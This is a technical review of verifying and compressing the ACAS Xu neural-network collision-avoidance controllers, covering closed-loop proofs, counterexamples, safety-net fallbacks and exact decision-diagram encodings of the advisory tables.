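In the second example, the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship has already left its path. If both aircraft flew straight on, they would pass about 4,250 ft apart, by the formula for closest approach given earlier. But the system advises clear of conflict for seven seconds and then a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns for almost a minute, until the ownship has turned through 88 degrees and the intruder is 254 ft away. The system has caused an NMAC. Collision rates from simulation can hide such cases, because the NMACs that the system prevents offset those it causes.

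In the fourth example, the intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, where the bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The ownship has been turning gently left for 85 seconds, and the intruder is 5,131 ft away at a bearing of −179.3 degrees. One second later the bearing is 179.4 degrees. The direction to the intruder has changed by only 1.3 degrees, but the network's input has jumped from one end of its range to the other, and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. After 16 seconds of strong right turns, the aircraft are 471 ft apart. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause but did not retrain the networks to confirm it. The drone networks of Irfan and colleagues do not have this jump.

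### Where the rounded system is safe

Many of the failures involve a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore limited the ownship to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second and halved the rounding steps for position and speed. The search then checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to an NMAC. This proved the rounded system safe at these ownship speeds, for every intruder speed and direction in the operating range. The proof failed at 950 to 1,000 ft per second, and further refinement led to the third example in the table.

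They also repeated the HorizontalCAS test on the larger ACAS Xu networks, using the same two fixed speeds. It took 61 seconds, or at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for the forward method. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method because the newer method checks for collisions only once a second, while the forward method can also allow for sensor error and inexact turns.

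The proofs apply only to the rounded system, so the original networks could still fail at 1,000 ft per second in some state that rounding leaves out. A manufacturer could avoid this gap by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, which Bak and Tran suggest could be attractive for certification. The controller would then behave like a large table again, with advisories that change in steps. If the 2016 network had fewer NMACs than its table because its scores were smooth, rounding might remove that advantage. The method also depends on having few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of rounded states.

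### What random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran simulated 300 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions, half of them with both aircraft at the same altitude. They used batches of 1.5 million, the size of the original 2016 test. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 NMACs on average. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or about one NMAC in 14 batches. A test of the original size would therefore probably have missed every failure involving a change in vertical separation.

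The failures that simulation did find were also less varied than those from the backward search. At the same altitude, the fastest ownship in the simulated failures flew at 452 ft per second, while the backward search found a case at 882. The slowest intruder flew at 928 ft per second, while the search found one at 390.

These rates do not measure the risk in real traffic, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range. Few drones will meet an intruder flying at 1,100 ft per second, which is about the speed of sound. In the fourth example, though, both aircraft fly at ordinary speeds, the drone at about 65 knots and the intruder at about 230 knots.

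### From the early networks to the certified system

The counterexamples show that the released networks are unsafe when they steer an aircraft on their own, even under ideal conditions, but not that the certified ACAS Xu is unsafe. The networks imitate a prototype table from years before the official standard, and Bak and Tran did not test the tables that the standard uses. The complete system also has vertical advisories and applies online costs before it chooses a turn.

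It is also unclear whether compression caused the failures. The first example may come from the limited range of the system, and the second could come from an error in the network or from a score in the prototype table. The backward search needs only an advisory for each rounded state, so it could also run on a table. Running it on the certified tables would show whether they have similar faults, and running it on the prototype table would show which faults the networks added.

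### Following exact shapes through chosen encounters

Before the backward search, several of the same researchers had reached a more reassuring result with a forward method. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues proved ten equal-altitude encounters safe, including a head-on approach and several in which one aircraft overtakes the other. In each encounter, the ownship could start anywhere within 5,000 ft to either side of a given point and 200 ft ahead of or behind it. Speeds and headings were fixed, and the network gave an advisory every two seconds.

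They used star sets instead of boxes. A star set consists of a centre and several directions in which one can move away from it, with linear limits on how far. Rotating, stretching or shifting a star set produces another star set, so the result doesn't have to be rounded up to a box. A star set can represent the slanted region in the VerticalCAS example exactly. When a set allows more than one advisory, the program pairs each advisory with the states that can lead to it. In an example with two possible advisories at each step, this leaves 512 sets after ten steps, while combining every set with every advisory would give 781,250.

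Two programs carried out the proofs. One, nnenum, took about three minutes per encounter, and the other, NNV, took 39 hours. Both found all ten encounters safe, but in two encounters they disagreed about the advisory at one step. In random simulations of one of these two, the ownship's position differed by up to about 1,100 ft between the programs. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect the cause is small differences in how the programs calculate the aircraft's motion. A closed-loop proof can thus depend on details of the simulation software, just as a proof about one decision can depend on rounding.

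The ten proofs cover only small regions around ten chosen points, so they are consistent with the counterexamples found later. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed eight test problems to bridge the gap between these small regions and the full range of encounters. The first varies only the intruder's starting position, and the eighth varies the position, the heading and both speeds over their full ranges. Sheikhi and Bak judged the eighth to be beyond the verification tools of the time. The released networks are already known to be unsafe on that problem, so with them it can test how well a tool finds failures but not how well it proves safety.

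The risk in their simulations also depended heavily on whether the intruder flew straight. In the eighth problem, 8 in a million encounters ended in an NMAC when the intruder flew straight, compared with between 411 and 599 in a million when it held a constant turn. Sheikhi and Bak offer harder variants with position errors of 100 ft, inexact turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second and a detailed model of an F-16 fighter. The yearly competition described by Ladner and colleagues still uses ACAS Xu only to test single decisions.

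### Proofs with no time limit

Most closed-loop tools follow an encounter for a fixed number of seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids this limit by starting from a proof about the aircraft's motion. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine continuous motion with repeated decisions. Engineers use it to prove that a system stays safe forever if the controller always picks from a set of permitted actions, called a control envelope.

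Suppose a car is approaching another from behind at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s² (invented numbers). It needs 40 m to match the other car's speed. If it makes one decision per second, it may keep its speed only when at least 40 m will remain a second later. It may therefore wait at 70 m, which leaves 50 m, but must brake at 55 m, where waiting would leave only 35 m. A controller that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, however long the trip. Proving a network safe therefore only requires showing that it never breaks the rule, which is again a property of single decisions.

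The rules for aircraft involve curved boundaries and many combinations of conditions. A simple expansion of the VerticalCAS rule could produce 39 trillion queries, which Teuber and colleagues reduced to about 19,000. They replaced the curves with straight segments, passed the queries to an existing verifier and checked each apparent violation against the exact curve. For one network, the straight segments had caused all the apparent violations.

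They used Jeannin and colleagues' envelope to test eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except clear of conflict, against intruders in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more. The network reversed it to a descent, and an avoidable NMAC followed six seconds later.

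Even the two successful proofs have limits. Teuber and colleagues left out decisions in which the network advises "clear of conflict". The system also switches between networks, so a flight that begins with a "do not climb" advisory can later depend on one of the six networks that failed. When the intruder was climbing or descending, the researchers found counterexamples for the two successful networks as well.

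These failures do not contradict the forward proof for VerticalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer used smaller networks and considered only states that an encounter can reach while the system is in control. Teuber and colleagues considered every state from which escape is still possible, including some that the system might never enter. Their test is harder to pass, but it also covers an aircraft whose system is switched on partway through an encounter.

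### Attempts to scale up and to repair

The size of the problem is still the main difficulty. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that the best closed-loop tools cannot yet handle the networks and motion found in practical applications. Their method extends branch and bound from single decisions to whole encounters. It joins all the time steps into one large calculation, with a copy of the network for each step and linear bounds on the aircraft's motion in between, so errors can cancel across steps instead of building up. It can split the range of a position or speed at any step, as well as the units of the network. The method clearly improves on earlier tools, but its formal model has one network whose output acts directly on the motion, whereas ACAS Xu picks one of five advisories and switches among 45 networks.

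A failed proof can also help correct a controller. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) work with controllers that round their inputs into cells and give one action for each cell. When their program finds a path to an unsafe state, it looks for a better action at the last step. If none exists, for instance because a car is going too fast to stop, it goes back one step at a time until it finds a decision that could have prevented the failure. It then changes the action only in the affected cells and checks the whole system again. Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers for cruise control, a docking manoeuvre and a car, but have not tried the method on aircraft collision avoidance. For a rounded ACAS Xu network, such a repair would mean storing a list of corrected advisories alongside the network.

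## Keeping part of the table where the network is wrong

A controller can give the right advisory every time even if its compressed network makes mistakes, as long as engineers know where all the mistakes are and store the correct answers for those places. In 2021, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* described such a controller. Damour and colleagues kept an extract of the ACAS Xu score table, called a safety net. The controller uses the safety net wherever the network might differ from the full table, and uses the network everywhere else.

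They treated the table itself as the requirement, because they thought the ten Reluplex properties too few for certification. That left the problem of what agreement with the table means between its grid points, where it has no entries. Their solution was to cut the input space into boxes with a grid point at each corner. A box passes if every advisory that the network can give anywhere inside it is one that the table gives at some corner:

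N(B) ⊆ T(B)

Here N(B) is the set of advisories the network gives in box B, and T(B) is the set the table gives at the box's corners. In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. In the others, a boundary between advisories runs through the box, and the network's boundary may lie anywhere inside it.

### One box from proof to flight

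In an invented example, a box covers intruders 7,000 to 9,000 ft away, at a bearing of 0 to 9 degrees and a relative heading of 171 to 180 degrees. The table gives weak left at the four corners at 7,000 ft and clear of conflict at the four corners at 9,000 ft, so the network is allowed to give either advisory in this box.

DeepPoly, a fast verifier that uses bound propagation, first calculates limits on the network's scores over the whole box:

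| Advisory | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −15 | −5 |
| Weak left | −12 | −6 |
| Weak right | −14 | −9 |
| Strong left | −30 | −18 |
| Strong right | −32 | −20 |

Neither strong turn can score highest, because weak left always scores at least −12. Weak right might, since it can reach −9 and both permitted advisories can fall below that. DeepPoly cannot determine whether weak right outscores both at any single point, so an exact verifier, either Reluplex or a program called Planet, searches the box for such a point. If there is none, the box passes. Otherwise, the whole box goes into the safety net, including the parts where the network is right.

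In flight, an intruder appears 7,600 ft away, with a bearing of 4 degrees and a relative heading of 176 degrees. A small program called the check module finds that these values fall in a stored box, so it takes the advisory from the safety net. If the lookup uses the nearest grid point, which is the corner at 7,000 ft, 0 degrees and 180 degrees, the advisory is weak left. Once the intruder moves into a box that passed, the module uses the network's advisory again.

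The rule for boxes does not quite guarantee that this system's outputs are exactly the same as the table's, although Damour and colleagues write that they are. Suppose that, at five neighbouring grid points in a row, the table gives a turn at the middle point and clear of conflict at the other four. Both boxes that meet at the middle point also have a corner with clear of conflict, so a network that gives clear of conflict along the whole row would pass, even though it omits the turn. Comparing the network with the table at every grid point, in addition to the proofs, would detect such mismatches.

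### What the box proofs covered

The 2021 proofs cover only encounters at the same altitude (τ = 0), with the ownship flying at 438 ft per second and the intruder at 414. The remaining inputs, which are distance, bearing and relative heading, are divided into 304,000 boxes. Damour and colleagues tested the released networks and two designs of their own. For each, DeepPoly took about a quarter of an hour, and the exact verifiers then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it could not decide. Most of these were boxes where the system orders a turn, because the scores there are close together.

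Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds as the worst case "most of the time", because slower aircraft usually lead to similar decisions. That is a weak basis for a guarantee, since many of the failures Bak and Tran found by searching backwards from collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. A safety net made for 438 and 414 ft per second has no corrections for the network's errors in such encounters.

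The slides of Pagetti's later talk, *CertifAI* (2023), from ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, also give results for varying speeds. Each of the two speeds is divided into 11 intervals, so there are 121 times as many boxes, or about 36.8 million.

| Networks | Boxes proved, fixed speeds | Time | Boxes proved, varying speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released networks | 84% | 5 days | no result | more than a year |
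| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| "Deellip" | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The slides do not define the labels. "Adversarial" probably means the networks were also trained on deliberately disturbed inputs, and "deellip" is a software library for networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a set rate. With fixed speeds, proofs for the "deellip" networks took less than 1/200 as long as proofs for the released networks. The training method can therefore determine whether a proof over the whole table is practical.

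The network may be right in a box without a proof, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose to show it. Storing such a box is safe and uses only extra memory. With varying speeds, however, even the "adversarial" networks left 2.4 million boxes to store.

### Three sizes for one system

Later papers give the size of this system as about 65, 122 or 218 megabytes. The two larger figures are for systems using networks that Damour and colleagues trained themselves. The system takes up 122 megabytes when the networks' layers are of equal width and 218 when they narrow from 128 units to 16.

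The layout of the equal-width networks already showed that 122 megabytes is almost certainly a mistake. The same check rules out 218 megabytes. A narrowing network has five layers of weights and constants:

- 5 × 128 + 128 = 768
- 128 × 64 + 64 = 8,256
- 64 × 32 + 32 = 2,080
- 32 × 16 + 16 = 528
- 16 × 5 + 5 = 85

The narrowing network has 11,717 numbers, so it should be smaller than an equal-width network, which has 13,305. Forty-five narrowing networks take up 2.1 megabytes.

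The sizes of the safety nets are more believable. Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kilobytes for the equal-width networks and 39 for the narrowing ones, which agreed with the table slightly more often. Each stored box takes 24 bytes, four for each of the six coordinates of two opposite corners. At that rate, 162 and 39 kilobytes correspond to about 6,750 and 1,600 boxes, or 2.2 and 0.5 per cent of the total. The running text of the 2021 paper instead gives about 4 kilobytes for each design, which would mean about 170 failed boxes. It also gives 974 kilobytes for the released networks, which corresponds to 13 per cent of the boxes, close to the 16 per cent in ANITI's slides.

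With all 45 networks, the 2021 system should therefore take up 2 to 3 megabytes. But the 24 bytes for each box record only where it is. Storing five two-byte scores for each of the box's eight corners would add up to 80 bytes per box, or about half a megabyte for the equal-width design.

The 65-megabyte figure is for a larger problem. Boniol and colleagues take it from the 2023 doctoral thesis of Arthur Clavière, one of Damour's co-authors. It covers the networks and the safety net, with one of the table's inputs fixed. If that input is τ and the speeds vary, each box has five dimensions and takes 40 bytes. The 2.4 million unproved boxes in the slides would then need 97 megabytes, so 65 is plausible.

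The network and its safety net would need more memory than a plain list of the best advisory in every state. Whichever input is fixed, each of the five certified tables is left with at most 9 million states, so at one byte per state the list would take up no more than 45 megabytes for all five.

### Checking every grid point instead

*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler safety net that stores single grid points where the network is known to fail. Two years later, Christensen and colleagues built such safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and published the code. A program runs each network on every grid point in its part of the table and stores the points where the advisory is wrong, so the method needs no verifier.

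| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in all | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

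(A mebibyte, MiB, is 1,048,576 bytes, about 5 per cent more than a megabyte.)

At the grid points, the combined system gives the table's advisory by construction, however bad the network is. A worse network only makes the list of corrections longer. Engineers could even replace the network with a rule that always gives "clear of conflict" and store a correction for every state that needs a turn. The method works like lossless file compression, in which a program predicts the data and stores a correction wherever the prediction is wrong.

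The VerticalCAS result may leave room for improvement. In their design search, Christensen and colleagues found that the median share of errors was ten to a hundred times lower for VerticalCAS than for HorizontalCAS, but in the final systems the average share is six times higher for VerticalCAS. A few very bad networks can raise the average without changing the median much, so perhaps one or two of the nine networks cause most of the 814,000 errors. Retraining only those might shrink the safety net considerably. Christensen and colleagues also expect that choosing a separate design for each network would help most in VerticalCAS.

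### Smaller than which table?

Christensen and colleagues compare both systems with a 4 GiB table, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS. But 4 GiB is the size of a table for the full ACAS Xu, in which the speeds vary. At four bytes per score, the HorizontalCAS table is 41 MiB and the VerticalCAS table is 1,252 MiB. Compared with these tables, the combined system is about nine times smaller for HorizontalCAS and about six times smaller for VerticalCAS.

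Even this comparison is too favorable to the networks, because the tables hold a score for every advisory and the final networks give only the best one. A table that also gave only the best advisory would be much smaller. The sizes below are in MiB. The packed version uses three bits to store one of the five horizontal advisories and four bits to store one of the nine vertical ones.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
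|---|---|---|
| Table with all scores | 41 | 1,252 |
| Network and safety net, as published | 4.8 | 222.8 |
| Network and safety net, denser encoding | 3.3 | 14.6 |
| Best advisory only, one byte per state | 2.1 | 34.8 |
| Best advisory only, packed | 0.8 | 17.4 |

As published, both systems are larger than a plain list of advisories. In HorizontalCAS, even the networks alone are larger. Each network's 21,105 weights and constants take up 84 kilobytes, while the 53,792 advisories it replaces would fit into 54 kilobytes.

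Christensen and colleagues do not make this comparison, but they propose a denser encoding. Their search structure uses 210 to 280 bytes for each stored point, although the point's coordinates and a one-byte advisory need only 13 bytes in HorizontalCAS and 17 in VerticalCAS. They estimate that the denser encoding would reduce the VerticalCAS system to 20 MiB, and multiplying out their figures gives the slightly lower value in the table. This is smaller than storing one byte per state and slightly smaller than the packed list. The change is not enough for HorizontalCAS, where the networks take up most of the space.

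They also suggest storing a point's position in the grid instead of its coordinates. Each correction would then need only four bytes, and the VerticalCAS system would shrink to about 4.5 MiB, a quarter of the packed list. The method can therefore save memory when each network stands in for millions of states, as in VerticalCAS.

The certified ACAS Xu tables are large enough for this, but the error rate also has to be low. A four-byte correction takes as much space as the packed advisories for about eleven states, so if the network is wrong in more than about 9 per cent of states, the corrections alone are larger than the packed list. In the comparison with the certified tables, the released network for a previous advisory of weak right was wrong in 7.7 per cent of the clear-of-conflict states and 31 per cent of the turn states. Networks trained on those tables would presumably do better,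 but nobody has yet published a complete safety net for them. Christensen and colleagues warn that a safety net for the full system would be considerably larger than theirs.

### Rounding to the grid

Checking the grid points doesn't show what the network does between them. Like Bak and Tran, Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding every measurement before the system uses it, in this case to the nearest grid point. The network then only receives inputs that the program has already checked.

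Rounding to the nearest grid point loses precision. In HorizontalCAS, neighbouring bearings are 9 degrees apart. For an intruder 21,000 ft away, rounding the bearing can move its assumed position by about 1,650 ft, more than three times the distance that defines a near mid-air collision. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the original table-based systems interpolate scores between grid points, so their own system behaves differently. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) lists the need to force continuous measurements onto an artificial grid as a drawback of ACAS Xu itself. The 2021 box proofs are stronger in this respect because they cover every point inside a box.

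Rounding has a practical advantage, though, because every grid point can be checked quickly. On the study's desktop computer, an evaluation took 20 microseconds on average for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS. At that speed, checking every grid point takes about 43 seconds for HorizontalCAS and 28 minutes for VerticalCAS. Even on an aircraft computer ten times slower, both checks would finish within five hours. Engineers could therefore repeat them on the exact program and hardware that will fly, which would cover arithmetic rounding errors that proofs about real numbers leave out.

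It also simplifies proofs about whole encounters. The combined system gives the same advisory in every state as a table with rounded inputs, so a proof that the table is safe would also hold for the combined system. However, a dangerous entry in the table would be just as dangerous in the combined system.

### Several intruders and uncertain positions

The final networks of 2026 give no scores, so they cannot average over uncertain states or combine results for several intruders. Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams also store only the best advisory, so they handle only one intruder.

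The networks that Damour and colleagues chose do give scores, but the proofs cover only which advisory ranks first in a single state. In the earlier example of an intruder that will probably pass at a safe distance, the averages were −30 for clear of conflict and −6.5 for weak left, so the system advised a turn. Suppose the network gives the same scores as the table, except that it scores clear of conflict at −20 instead of −100 in the collision state, which has a weight of 0.3. It still ranks the correct advisory first in each state, so neither state needs a correction. But the average for clear of conflict is now −6, so the system advises no manoeuvre.

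The guarantee therefore applies only to one intruder whose position is known exactly. Extending it to scores would be difficult, because a network almost never reproduces a score exactly, so the safety net would have to store nearly every state. Engineers would instead have to accept small errors in the scores and prove that these errors cannot change the advisory once the scores are averaged and combined.

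### When a trusted controller takes over

Safety nets are one form of run-time assurance, in which a complex controller runs under supervision and a simpler, trusted one takes over when necessary. Engineers often use approved fallbacks of this kind in avionics. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, apply it to autonomous systems that use deep learning.

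A Simplex system usually switches when the complex controller is about to do something that the trusted one could not recover from. In the earlier example of a car closing on another at 20 m/s, a network could drive as long as the gap would still be at least 40 m after the next second. Otherwise, a simple program would brake. Nobody has to understand the network, but the designers must know the braking distance, and the switch must act while the car can still stop in time.

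A safety net switches to the table wherever engineers have found in advance that the network disagrees with it, which they can only do because the table exists. A network that interprets camera images, for example, has no such table, so a monitor has to estimate during operation whether the output can be trusted. Many monitors look for inputs unlike those used in training. According to ANITI's slides, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images can reject correct outputs and miss errors on familiar images. Designers must also set a threshold for how suspicious an input has to be before the monitor rejects it, which a safety net doesn't need. If the threshold is too low, the monitor keeps interrupting a network that works, and if it is too high, errors get past.

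This approach does need a switch that is never wrong, because a single missed box lets the network provide the output where engineers know it may fail. Christensen and colleagues created a file format for safety nets. One of its requirements, published in the software index Ecosyste.ms, is that the stored table must make it possible to determine, for any valid input, whether the table or the network must provide the output.

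The system must also use the table when a measurement lies exactly on the border between a stored box and one that passed. An input outside the grid, such as a speed the safety net does not cover, must not reach the network as if it were valid. Even in the worst case, there must be enough time to search for a stored entry and then either read it or run the network, whichever is slower. The published averages of 20 and 46 microseconds leave a large margin, but they are for a single evaluation on a desktop computer.

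The safety net must also be built for the exact network on board. Retraining changes which answers are wrong, so an old list of corrections may miss new errors. Even translating the network into another programming language can change its answers. ANITI's tool for converting networks to C code reproduces their outputs to within about a millionth, but a difference that small could still change the advisory when two scores are almost tied.

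Finally, with boxes, the handover between network and table can itself change the advisory. Inside a box that passed, the network may place the boundary between a turn and clear of conflict differently from the nearest-point lookup in the stored box next to it. An intruder that crosses from one box to the other can then trigger a change of advisory that neither the network nor the table would have produced alone. The new advisory becomes the "previous advisory" for the next second and affects later decisions. Simulating whole encounters could show how often this happens. Damour and colleagues developed simulation tests that compare their design with the table, but they did so because networks are opaque and cannot be traced to requirements. They also planned a reachability analysis. With rounded inputs, the handover cannot change the advisory, because both sources give the table's advisory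 at every grid point.

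## Compressing the table exactly, without a network

A network with a complete safety net gives the table's advisory at every grid point, so its only advantage over the table is that it takes less memory. If another exact method saved as much memory, engineers could do without the network, its proofs and its list of corrections. The decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built in 2026 come close to this. They reproduce every advisory in the five certified ACAS Xu tables and take up a total of 12 megabytes, but they do not preserve the scores.

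### Folding the table

Origami compression, which Julian and colleagues tested alongside the network in 2016, splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pairing of a previous advisory with a possible new one. As an invented example, suppose that for one encounter geometry, one of these tables has scores of −50, −30 and −10 at three values of τ, and another has −45, −25 and −5. Subtracting the lowest score in each set from all three leaves 0, 20 and 40 in both. The compression program can store that pattern once, along with the two offsets, −50 and −45. Because left and right turns are mirror images, the program also checks for patterns that match after reflection.

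Whole remainders seldom match exactly, so a tolerance determines how much two may differ and still share one copy.

| Remainders kept | Size | States where the best advisory changed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 812.6 MB | 0.34% |
| 8 | 492.6 MB | 0.36% |
| 7 | 446.9 MB | 5.98% |
| 1 | 172.7 MB | 11.61% |

Going from eight remainders to seven saved 46 megabytes but made wrong advisories 16 times as common. With only one remainder, the system followed much the same strategy at τ = 60 as at τ = 0, so it alerted for intruders that were still well separated vertically.

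Origami could not have met the target of 120 megabytes, because subtracting 45.7 megabytes for each remainder still leaves 127 megabytes for the offsets alone. At 45.7 megabytes each, all 25 tables would take up about 1.1 gigabytes, or two bytes per score. The most faithful version therefore saved less than 30 per cent compared with storing the table at that precision. Khataei and Bazargan (2026), in *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications*, present a related method that reproduces every value exactly, but they tested it only on small 12-bit tables.

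### Decision trees

In their 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues tried decision trees. Each branching point compares one input with a threshold, such as a distance of 9,000 ft, and each end point stores the average scores of the states that reach it. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave the wrong advisory in more than 6 per cent of states, compared with 2.02 per cent for the 2.4-megabyte network. A tree could reproduce the table exactly if it kept branching until all the states at each end point had the same scores, but it might then be larger than the table.

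Trees have two likely disadvantages here. The boundary between turning and not turning depends on several variables at once, and a tree that tests one variable at a time can approximate a slanted boundary only with many small steps. Branches also never rejoin, so a pattern that occurs in many parts of the table needs a separate copy in each.

### A decision diagram with three variables

A binary decision diagram avoids the second problem because its branches can rejoin. It consists of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, with a single copy of any part that would otherwise repeat. Boniol and colleagues illustrate this with the function

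(x and y) or (y and z)

To give it a meaning, let x stand for "the intruder is approaching", y for "it is near" and z for "it is ahead". The system should turn when the function is true. A full tree has one question at the top, two below it and four below those, or seven in all. In the order x, z, y, the diagram needs only three:

- Approaching? If yes, go to "Near?". If no, go to "Ahead?".
- Ahead? If yes, go to "Near?". If no, clear of conflict.
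- Near? If yes, turn. If no, clear of conflict.

Two simplifications produce this result. The first removes a question when its answer makes no difference, such as "Ahead?" for an approaching intruder. The second merges the two identical copies of "Near?" that remain.

The number of questions in the diagram depends on their order. In the order x, y, z, it needs four because the two copies of "Near?" no longer match. For an approaching intruder, "yes" means turn, while for any other intruder it leads to "Ahead?".

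### From the certified tables to C code

Boniol and colleagues turned the inputs of ACAS Xu into yes-or-no variables by numbering the grid values of each input and writing the numbers in binary. The time τ and the two speeds need four bits each, and the distance, bearing and relative heading need six each. Each of the five tables, one for each previous advisory, becomes a function of 30 bits.

They used Gray code, a form of binary in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. In ordinary binary, going from 7 to 8 changes all four bits, from 0111 to 1000. In Gray code, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, and if their codes differ in a single bit, the question about that bit can often be removed.

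For each advisory, the program built a diagram of all the states in which the table gives that advisory. Boniol and colleagues then checked that every state belonged to exactly one of the five diagrams. This makes one diagram redundant, because any state that isn't in the other four must be in the fifth. They removed the largest, which was the one for weak left when the previous advisory was strong right.

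Omitting an advisory also affects how invalid inputs are handled. Thirty bits allow about 1.07 billion combinations, but each table has only 90 million states. As the paper describes the construction, the other 92 per cent of combinations all produce the omitted advisory. A corrupted input could therefore produce a weak left turn instead of an error, unless the software first checks that the input is valid.

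A standard program library then searched for a better order of questions. For a previous advisory of strong right, this reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The new order puts the coarse bits of distance, heading, bearing and speed first and most of the fine detail later. Boniol and colleagues restarted the search from this order, and the order barely changed, which they take as a sign that it is close to the best possible. But a search that makes small improvements tends to stay where it stopped, even if a much better order exists.

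Finally, they converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code, with a few hundred more to evaluate them. They ran this code on every table entry, and all the advisories matched. The five tables have 449 million entries, so at the average speeds they measured, checking them all would take about three and a half minutes on a desktop computer and less than an hour on the slowest board they tried. The result applies to grid points, and measurements between them have to be rounded to the nearest one.

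### How small and how fast

The table below gives sizes in megabytes for each previous advisory. The second row gives the size of a plain list of the best advisory in every state, at three bits per state.

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with scores | 944 | 944 | 944 | 944 | 944 |
| Packed list of advisories | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
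| Decision diagram | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Nine networks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The diagrams are 340 to 520 times smaller than the tables, but much of that reduction comes from leaving out the scores. They are 12 to 19 times smaller than the packed list, which also has no scores. The networks are smaller still, but they are not exact.

Other exact methods might do even better. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) compared exact representations of 25 controllers from other fields. Decision trees had fewer nodes than bit-level diagrams for 20 of them, and were 73 per cent smaller on average, but the diagram had fewer nodes for the largest controller, which has 16.6 million states. The paper also combined the two approaches in a diagram whose nodes compare an input with a threshold, which was 16 per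 cent smaller than the trees on average. One step gives inputs that can never occur whatever output makes the diagram smallest. This shrank one diagram by more than two thirds, and ACAS Xu has many unused bit combinations that it could exploit. Nobody seems to have tried these methods on the certified tables.

Boniol and colleagues measured running times in microseconds with 10 million random states, using the diagram for strong right, one of the two largest.

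| Hardware | Network, average | Network, longest | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.45 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 5,267 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |
| FPGA | not tested | not tested | 1.4 | 2.2 |

On the four small boards, the diagram was 25 to 70 times faster than the network on average. Its longest times probably reflect interruptions by other software, since the diagram needs only a limited number of simple steps. The FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, ran without an operating system, and its longest time was close to the average. But a single diagram used more than 70 per cent of the chip's fast memory, so the chip could not hold all five diagrams at once.

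Some of the other measurements look doubtful. The shortest time recorded for the network on the desktop was 0.009 microseconds, far too short for its roughly 13,000 multiplications, so some of the timed calls probably never evaluated the network. If so, the network's true average time is higher than reported, and the diagram's advantage is larger. The original table took 123 microseconds per lookup on the desktop, which suggests the computer was reading parts of it from disk.

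The network takes 514 microseconds per evaluation, so it could evaluate 300 combinations of intruder and possible position in 0.15 seconds, well within the one second between advisories. The diagrams cannot do this at any speed, because combining the results requires scores, which the diagrams do not provide.

### What is lost with the scores

With intruders on both sides, the diagram gives a right turn for one and a left turn for the other. It doesn't show which threat is worse or whether flying straight on would be better.

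Uncertain measurements cause the same difficulty. In the earlier example of an intruder that will probably pass at a safe distance, averaging the scores led to a turn. If the table stored only the best advisory for each state, the system could at most take a weighted vote, and "clear of conflict" would win 0.7 to 0.3.

The online costs, which adjust the scores in flight, are easier to deal with. If an adjustment depends only on the table's inputs, engineers could apply it before building the diagrams, but they would then have to rebuild the diagrams each time they retuned the system.

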